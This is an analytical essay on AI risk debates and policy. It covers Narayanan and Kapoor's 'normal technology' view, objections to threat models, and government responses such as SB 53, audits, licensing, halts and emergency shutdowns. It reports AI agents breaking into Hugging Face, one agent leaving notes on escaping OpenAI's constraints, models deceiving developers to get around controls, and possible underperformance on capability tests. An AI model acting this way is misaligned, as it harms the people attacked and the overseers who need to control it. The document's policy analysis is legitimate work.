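Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to progress most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies collect more realistic data, which they used to improve the driving further. But this took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much companies could expand testing at each stage.

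The economy has mostly developed as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. They report that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs, because economic growth has been average, US unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate. The rapid spread of chatbots is weaker evidence against their view than it seems. About 40% of US adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and the 40% includes people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month.

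In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. AI companies may now be a counterexample. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. An AI company can reorganise its work around a new model without waiting for a regulator or rebuilding a factory. This is only one industry, but it's the one where fast adoption could speed up AI development.

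Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will abruptly speed up AI research, because AI development already relies heavily on AI and they expect that reliance to grow gradually. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 on two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended research. Two cases are weak evidence, and agents could speed up research a good deal without being able to do all of it.

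The slow-adoption argument also doesn't cover misuse, and people who cite it as a reason not to worry about hackers or terrorists are misapplying it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), the two authors' reply to Thompson, points out that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. It says the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

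### Power rather than intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of "superintelligence" incoherent. They think that the intelligence of different species can't be measured on a single scale, and that the property that matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think AI should be compared with people who use AI.

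"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI will far outperform people, as it does in chess. When a task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools and people keep control of the overall system.

This is a good argument against a careless use of the word "superintelligence", but many threat models don't need it. Carlsmith's requires only systems that outperform people at something that brings power. The comparison with people who use AI also assumes that the AI works for them. If AI does nearly all of a team's work, the people on the team are powerful only as long as it follows their instructions, and the dispute is about whether it will.

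Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They say AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI may be slow to affect jobs but disputes both predictions.

The prediction about forecasting would fail if AI clearly beat teams of superforecasters over several rounds of elections. The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor were unimpressed by an experiment in which AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give willingly. An AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would be very useful to a fraudster, but by that standard it wouldn't refute their prediction.

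### Control from outside the model

Most AI safety work tries to make systems well-intentioned, or at least well-behaved. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can't be the main defence because whether a model's help is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A marketer and a criminal, for example, could send the same request for a persuasive email. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email filters, browser protections and staff training, which work no matter who wrote the message.

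For systems that act by themselves, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and access to only what a task requires. It argues against having a person approve every action, because the person would soon approve everything without looking, or a less careful competitor would win.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will adopt most of these controls out of self-interest. For example, the cautious self-driving car company Waymo came out ahead of its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence.

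The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were evidence against that expectation. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor write that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that OpenAI hadn't used them. They admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly its cyber skills could improve.

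This is a large concession, because the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks doesn't protect anyone from a model that can break into another company during a test. Market pressure is also weaker when nobody knows whose system did the damage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the FBI before it knew who, or what, had attacked it. The title uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that people should expect in a complex system with tightly linked parts.

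Narayanan and Kapoor still think additional spending would help more if it went to control rather than alignment. They no longer treat control as an easy application of old security methods, and say it will keep up with AI only if companies invest enough. Scott Alexander, a prominent critic of their view, describes the agents' work in *The Hugging Face Incident* as a "nation-state level attack" that used a previously unknown software flaw. If he is right about the skill involved, outside controls will have to withstand very capable attackers.

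They also argue that the incidents support their *continuity hypothesis*, because the agents' behaviour came to light while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. For example, one agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, explaining how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints, according to a Reuters report quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. An agent that was good at hiding its behaviour wouldn't have left them where staff could find them. But warnings help only if someone notices them in time, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January break-in.

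The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system which took orders so literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. This is convincing for clumsy systems, but much less so for a system that behaves well until it has the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it, partly because developers can examine a model's internal workings. Their most important disagreement with people such as Yudkowsky is probably over whether detection will keep up with deception.

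Their optimism has one large exclusion. They leave out military AI, on which a coup might depend.

### Six objections and how to test them

Narayanan and Kapoor, along with other critics, object to how people build and use threat models. Each objection depends on checkable facts.

| Objection | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can give a meaningful probability for an unprecedented catastrophe | Estimates stay orders of magnitude apart as evidence builds up | Forecasters who disagreed converge, and prove accurate about smaller AI incidents |
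| A long chain of plausible steps seems likelier than it is | The early steps happen often and the later ones never follow | Whole chains succeed about as often as analysts estimated |
| No observation could refute some of the models | Believers raise their estimates after an incident but never lower them after quiet years | They name in advance what would change their minds, and then change them |
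| Attention to extreme harm crowds out present harm | Concern, money or legislation for present harms falls as attention to extreme harm rises | Both rise together |
| Developers exaggerate danger because it makes their products look powerful | Independent testers find much less ability than developers report | Independent testers agree, and developers accept large losses because of the danger |
| Developers' own threat models are too mild or too narrow | Serious incidents keep happening in ways the models left out | Nearly all serious incidents follow routes that developers had listed |

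### Probabilities without a precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can price a car policy using data from many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has neither a *reference class* of similar past events nor a precise model, so any estimate is a personal judgement.

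Estimates of the risk are far apart. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument, Soares gave a probability nearly four million times as high as Thorstad's. In METR's small pilot survey, experts and superforecasters gave different estimates despite agreeing about the pace of AI progress.

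The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats 5% or 10% as a measurement. But it applies equally to low estimates, because without a reference class, Thorstad's tiny figure has no firmer basis than Soares's high one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements effectively ruled out an impact. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation won't show that it was impossible. The distinction is useful for deciding what to study, and astronomers did respond to YR4 by measuring it more carefully, but it doesn't show that a risk is small.

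"AI as Normal Technology" uses earlier general-purpose technologies as the reference class for its own prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Thompson objects that AI may not belong in that class, because its developers don't know in advance which dangerous abilities will emerge.

### Long stories

Detail makes a story more believable even though each added detail makes it less probable. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, which can't be right, since relations could also break off for other reasons.

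Readers of *AI 2027* or the story of Sable could easily make the same mistake. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as Carlsmith did, helps correct it, though it can make the estimate too low.

AISI's simulated network comes closest to testing a whole chain of steps. Models can now complete it, but it covers only the technical steps. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their September essay that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech and that their main barrier is getting paid. For loss of control, nobody has observed much more than the first few steps.

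### Models that fit any evidence

Suppose people who fear an AI takeover say they were right when one system misbehaves, and say another must be hiding its intentions when it behaves perfectly. Neither result is then evidence for their theory, because they would have counted any behavior as support.

Evidence should be able to lower a person's estimate of a risk as well as raise it. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10% chance that AI agents are developing dangerous aims. She puts the chance of a public break-in within a year at 60% if they are and 20% if they aren't. After a break-in, her estimate should rise to 25%. After a year without one, it should fall to about 5%. Someone who expects dangerous systems to avoid attracting attention can reasonably lower their estimate less after a year without a break-in, but then the clumsy break-ins of 2026 shouldn't raise it much either.

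In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which set out five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has seen signs of loss of control. At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. In August, the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated the summer's incidents level 2.

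The institute was right to publish the scale first, and a summer without incidents would have left the rating lower. But the institute graded its own prediction, and it counts broad signs such as deception and manipulation. Others might have rated the same events level 1 because the events began in controlled tests. A scale would be a stricter test if outsiders applied it and it specified what would lower the level.

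### Present harms

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* warns that such talk could drown out "the more sober public deliberation that the technology deserves". Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than a takeover. They expect these harms to come from people and companies pursuing their own interests, and to be extremely serious but probably not existential.

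In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that people can worry about both. It doesn't show how legislators divide their time or how foundations divide their money, where one cause could more easily displace another.

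The normal-technology view leaves room for regulating AI. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar points out that the view is not an argument against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### What developers gain

Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, so a company's warnings can serve as marketing. After the attack on Hugging Face, Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether this was the first runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". The evidence is strongly against a stunt. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI later paused training and shelved a model, which cost it far more than publicity was likely to bring.

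A milder and more plausible version of the objection is that developers may describe real events in ways that flatter their models. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* says the event should alarm security leaders, but not for the reasons OpenAI gave. Recorded Future sells security intelligence, so it has its own interest in how the event is described.

Independent tests are a better way to check warnings from developers than guessing at the developers' motives. So far, AISI's cyber tests have supported those warnings more than the laboratory trial with novices has.

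Companies can also gain by playing down the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some opponents of California's AI safety bill were self-interested companies. The LessWrong reply suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and the reply's author admits to wanting this as well.

### Too mild or too narrow

Developers prefer threats they can test for, so their frameworks concentrate on a few capabilities. Other critics say this focus leaves out dangers that are unfamiliar, slow or spread across many organisations.

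Claude's break-ins support these objections. Anthropic says a misconfigured test led to them, yet the pathways in its Risk Report exclude honest mistakes by a model. Leaving out mistakes was reasonable because the list was about misalignment. But a reader who took it as a list of the ways Claude might attack someone would have missed the way it actually happened.

Slow harms are even easier to miss. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control, one speaker calls the most dangerous scenario "losing control so gradually that we don't notice until it's too late". *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies the ideas of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, also treats loss of control as an unfolding process, and recommends looking "up the chain", from the AI system to the monitoring around it and the organisation that runs it. Hugging Face found a weakness of this kind,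 which no test of an AI model's abilities would have revealed. After the attack, it changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

A danger that could come from anywhere is very hard to test for, so supporters of broader threat models would have to name measurable signs. For example, a hospital could switch off its AI systems for a day each year, with backups ready, and record which jobs the staff could still do. If the staff could do less each year while the AI passed every safety test, that would be evidence of a slow loss of control that developers' present models would miss. No decline would be evidence against such a loss.

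## Government responses and the premises they rest on

Governments have to respond to these threats before anyone knows which account of AI progress is right. They may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*. The dilemma is harder when there is less time between the first clear warning and irreversible harm.

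### Laws that wait for harm

Many safety laws follow an accident that shows what needs fixing. With AI, this works only if governments can pass a law and put it into effect after the first visible harm and before irreversible harm occurs.

Suppose AI systems start to cause obvious damage at 180 points on a capability index and could cause irreversible damage at 200. At 15 points a year, roughly today's pace on the Epoch index, the gap between the two would last 16 months. A law that came into force a year after the obvious damage began would have four months to spare. At ten times the pace, the gap would last about seven weeks, and the law would be more than ten months late. If a single new model gained all 20 points, there would be no gap.

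Legislatures are unlikely to become fast enough to fix this. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for recommendations in September and published them in November. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reports that Newsom said on 23 November that his staff had drafted a bill. That is very quick for a government, but the draft still came more than four months after the break-in.

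Legislators could instead pass a law in advance and let harm trigger it. That removes most of the delay, but someone still has to notice the harm. California's current law, SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident." Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm to have happened already. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. This trigger is much more useful if AI advances quickly, because it can come before anyone gets hurt, but a model that deceives its developer well enough to go undetected won't trigger a report.

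If progress is gradual, waiting lets legislators see how a harm happened and write a narrower rule. The table sorts the main responses by the pace of progress they assume. A "jump" means any advance too fast for institutions to respond to.

| Response | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Laws triggered by visible harm | Only if progress is gradual |
| Licences that rely on occasional tests | Only if progress is gradual |
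| Limits on the pace of development | Only if a jump is likely |
| A negotiated halt | Mainly if a jump is likely |
| Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects | Only if a jump is likely |
| Reporting on automated research, and auditors inside companies | In both cases |
| Checks before a developer uses a model internally | In both cases |
| Emergency powers, emergency plans and resilience | In both cases |

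The halt is a partial exception because someone who expects people to lose control gradually but permanently could also support one. How likely a jump must be to justify a response also depends on how drastic the response is. A government might reasonably pay for a cheap precaution against a jump it thinks has a one in twenty chance of happening, but it should want much better evidence before threatening another country's data centres.

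### The rules in force

By early December 2026, binding rules mostly required developers to document how they were addressing risk and to report serious incidents. None limited how fast a company could automate its research.

| Measure | Status | Does it reach AI used inside the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, but the developer chooses how to assess the risk |
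| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, with yearly audits from 2028 | Audits could check this where the developer's safety framework covers it |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025; the code is voluntary | Partly, but a purely internal model may be exempt |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Yes, during training, but with no enforcement |
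| US-China dialogue | Agreed in September 2026 | No |

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model, and send the state regular summaries of that risk. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the means to check them. New York revised its law to follow California's closely. The audits in Illinois are a significant addition because they require someone outside the company to check whether it has complied. Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that several bipartisan proposals in Congress would impose similar duties nationally, but none is law.

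The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice, which calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company that kept its best model for research could argue that the model fits this description.

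Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. This is a serious gap if an acceleration starts inside a company.

The White House accord looks better on this point. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The audits would be more useful if someone outside the company could act on the findings. The signatories met officials on 3 December and, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), agreed to hire an external auditor by the end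 of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

US AI policy could soon change in other ways too. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trump could still veto the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

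The talks between the United States and China are at an earlier stage. In September, the two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to both official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, later said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump then announced "joint guardrails", but no details were available on what they would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's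 *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Reports and resident auditors

Reporting rules rest on the premise that the first evidence of an acceleration will appear inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want these companies to tell governments and auditors how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide their spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help economists estimate the returns to research effort. Companies would also report how they decide to give AI a larger role in research, and any incidents involving internal systems.

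Quarterly reports and half-yearly tests could be long out of date if progress became much faster. An auditor working inside the company would see the change as it happened. Chan and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, as one model.

Auditors also have to be able to deliver bad news. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to be invited back, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's advisers suggest that the state could license auditors and assign them to companies. The advisers also want developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development.

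If no acceleration is coming, reporting and audits would mainly take staff time and audit fees and create some risk of leaking trade secrets. Those drawbacks seem acceptable, partly because the reports would help show whether an acceleration is coming. A public auditor could also have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted when METR investigated its progress.

### Permission to use a model

Capability-based licensing would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model above a set level of ability. Stricter versions would require approval before the developer's own staff could use it. The premises are that tests can recognise dangerous abilities and that a company shouldn't be the only judge of them. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could evaluate systems before internal use, and that some automated research could run on computers with no outside connection,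 so that nobody can steal the model and it can't escape. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California's advisers want independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

Requiring a licence only for release does little about an intelligence explosion, because the model doing the research might never go on sale. A rule on internal use covers that model, but it also slows the research. If a company builds a new generation of models every six months, and each has to wait two months for approval before it can help build the next, the company completes three generations in two years instead of four. That delay is much of the rule's benefit if the models are dangerous, but if they aren't, it only deprives users of a generation of better models.

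Licensing might also entrench the largest firms. A $20 million review is a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts. Narayanan and Kapoor object to licensing partly because it would concentrate AI among a few companies, making society more vulnerable if one of their systems failed.

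The usual response is to exempt smaller developers from the strictest duties, as SB 53 does. This works while dangerous models require huge amounts of money and compute, but works badly if a small team finds the kind of missing insight that some people expect to cause a jump. Chan and colleagues offer a better test. They would apply the strongest rules to companies of any size whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a set level of it.

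A different objection is that detailed rules go out of date. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the state laws' emphasis on transparency for this reason in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He is probably right about rules that prescribe particular tests or safeguards. But transparency protects people only if someone has the power to act on the information disclosed.

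### A speed limit or a halt

Supporters of limiting the pace of AI development think that AI could advance faster than the people responsible can make it safe, and that those people would use the extra time well. Chan and colleagues list a cap on the rate of capability growth as one option. In the example above, a cap of 30 points a year would lengthen the time between the first harm and irreversible harm from seven weeks to eight months. That might still be too short for legislators to pass a law, but regulators could use their existing powers.

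Such a cap is twice today's pace, so it would do little to restrict companies if progress stayed gradual. That makes it one of the more attractive responses for someone who doubts that a jump will happen. But the progress it limits is hard to measure. A leap in one dangerous skill would barely change a broad index, and a company close to the limit would have a reason to make its model look worse on the tests.

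The California proposal would let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Two news reports describe its scope differently. Random Lengths News describes a model that can design its successor without human input, which no company claims to have, so a rule limited to such models might apply too late. CalMatters describes limits on using AI to design AI. Companies do this every day, and a rule that broad could restrict ordinary programming tools.

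The industry has its own proposals. After a July 2026 open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. That is understandable, since a company that slows down alone mostly falls behind, and competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law. A common pace would probably need government backing.

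The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. In 2025 it drafted an international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the level at which SB 53 applies. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility, and countries would ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The proposal rests on the premise that developers would otherwise build superintelligence before anyone learned to control it.

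If that assumption is false, a halt could do enormous harm. Suppose AI would have led to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. Delaying it by three years would mean 300,000 more deaths. Supporters reply that most benefits would still come later, whereas extinction is permanent. By this arithmetic, the halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by just 0.004 percentage points. But nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, and the same reasoning would justify stopping almost any technology that someone could connect to extinction. Supporters therefore need a better argument than the size of the stakes, as well as a plan for dealing with the hardware overhang when the halt ends.

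Verification is also a problem. Countries have a fair chance of finding a huge secret training run, because large data centres use a lot of power and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed limit on training compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of the permitted size could achieve what had previously taken 27 times as much compute. To keep capability constant, countries would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to less than 4 × 10²². MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people developing a better algorithm than a warehouse full of chips.

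Inspection also works better against slow projects than fast ones. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret project. If the project takes five years, they have an 83% chance of finding it in time. If AI researchers can finish it in six months, the chance falls to 16%. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop verification tools now, before they need an agreement. This is sensible even for people who oppose a halt, because it costs little and a government can't negotiate seriously over a promise it can't check.

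### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states will stop each other from racing to superintelligence. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with covert cyber attacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this threat would deter states from trying, and they call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

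The argument for deterrence assumes that a jump in AI capability would be large enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one, and that rivals could see the jump coming and stop it. If AI gives only a modest and gradual advantage, the policy risks a war over little. If the jump is real but rivals can't see it coming, deterrence fails just as one country is about to gain a decisive lead.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were among the early critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear exchange, the victim retaliates for an attack that everyone can see, whereas with AI a state would have to strike first, based on incomplete intelligence about software. Acceleration driven by software is especially hard to observe because it could happen on existing chips, in data centres that also serve customers, with nothing new for satellites to photograph. The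 risk of a mistake would also accumulate. If each year brought a 5% chance that one side misread the other badly enough to attack, the chance of an attack within ten years would be 40%.

Defenders of the strategy can reply that governments will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not the policy has a name. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear what they would respond to and how, and to build data centres away from cities. Chan and colleagues also warn that the prospect of an intelligence explosion could provoke a pre-emptive attack, and recommend clarifying how deterrence would work to avoid unexpected escalation. This clarity seems the most useful part of the idea, because a state can say what would alarm it, and share information about incidents, without relying on sabotage to keep the peace.

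If AI agents broke into a Chinese power company as they did into Hugging Face, Washington could use its new channel with Beijing to admit the mistake quickly. That might prevent China from treating the break-in as an American attack.

### Emergency powers and resilience

California cannot currently order a dangerous model shut down. Under the November proposal, officials could do so immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it. Developers would also have to show that they can shut a model down, an ability that is useful even if the state never gives the order.

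This power rests on the assumption that officials would learn of the danger in time and that the developer would be unable or unwilling to act. If officials are wrong, hospitals and businesses could suddenly lose a system they depend on. Officials could also abuse the power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

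The California proposal includes some safeguards against abuse of a shutdown order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, and the state would have to investigate afterwards. These safeguards are good against prolonged abuse but weaker against brief abuse, because a company could lose several days of business before a judge ruled. This weakness may be unavoidable, since an order that had to wait for a full hearing would be of little use against a system copying itself to other computers. A shutdown order would have no effect on open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

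Resilience means limiting the damage when prevention fails and recovering quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor centre their approach on it, and Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion far more seriously, also recommend it. They want governments to fund medical countermeasures, keep emergency plans for several kinds of AI crisis, and learn to use AI safely in their own work so they can respond faster. They would also give citizens and civil society AI tools for detecting and challenging unlawful uses of AI, including by the government. Few other proposals address the threat of a coup by the people who control AI.

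Most of this spending would be useful even if the worst fears about AI are wrong. A vaccine factory helps against natural diseases, and a hospital that can work without its computers can also cope with a power cut or an attack by ordinary hackers. Expensive preparations can still be wasted, but the downside is much smaller than that of a halt or an air strike.

When governments need to start preparing depends on the pace of AI progress. If progress is gradual, they can build many defences as each threat becomes clearer, but if a jump comes, they will have only what they built beforehand. One response is to wait for superintelligent AI to solve these problems, provided that it does what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some problems can't wait that long, because they arise earlier or the chance to deal with them disappears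 first.

Resilience helps least against a permanent loss of control, because it depends on people still being in charge of the recovery. This is the strongest reason to combine it with auditors and checks on internal use, which could catch the problem earlier. War games that simulate an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues recommend, are also a cheap way for governments to find out how well prepared they are. One exercise could give ministers only their existing powers and the seven weeks from the example above, then record which decisions they failed to make in time.
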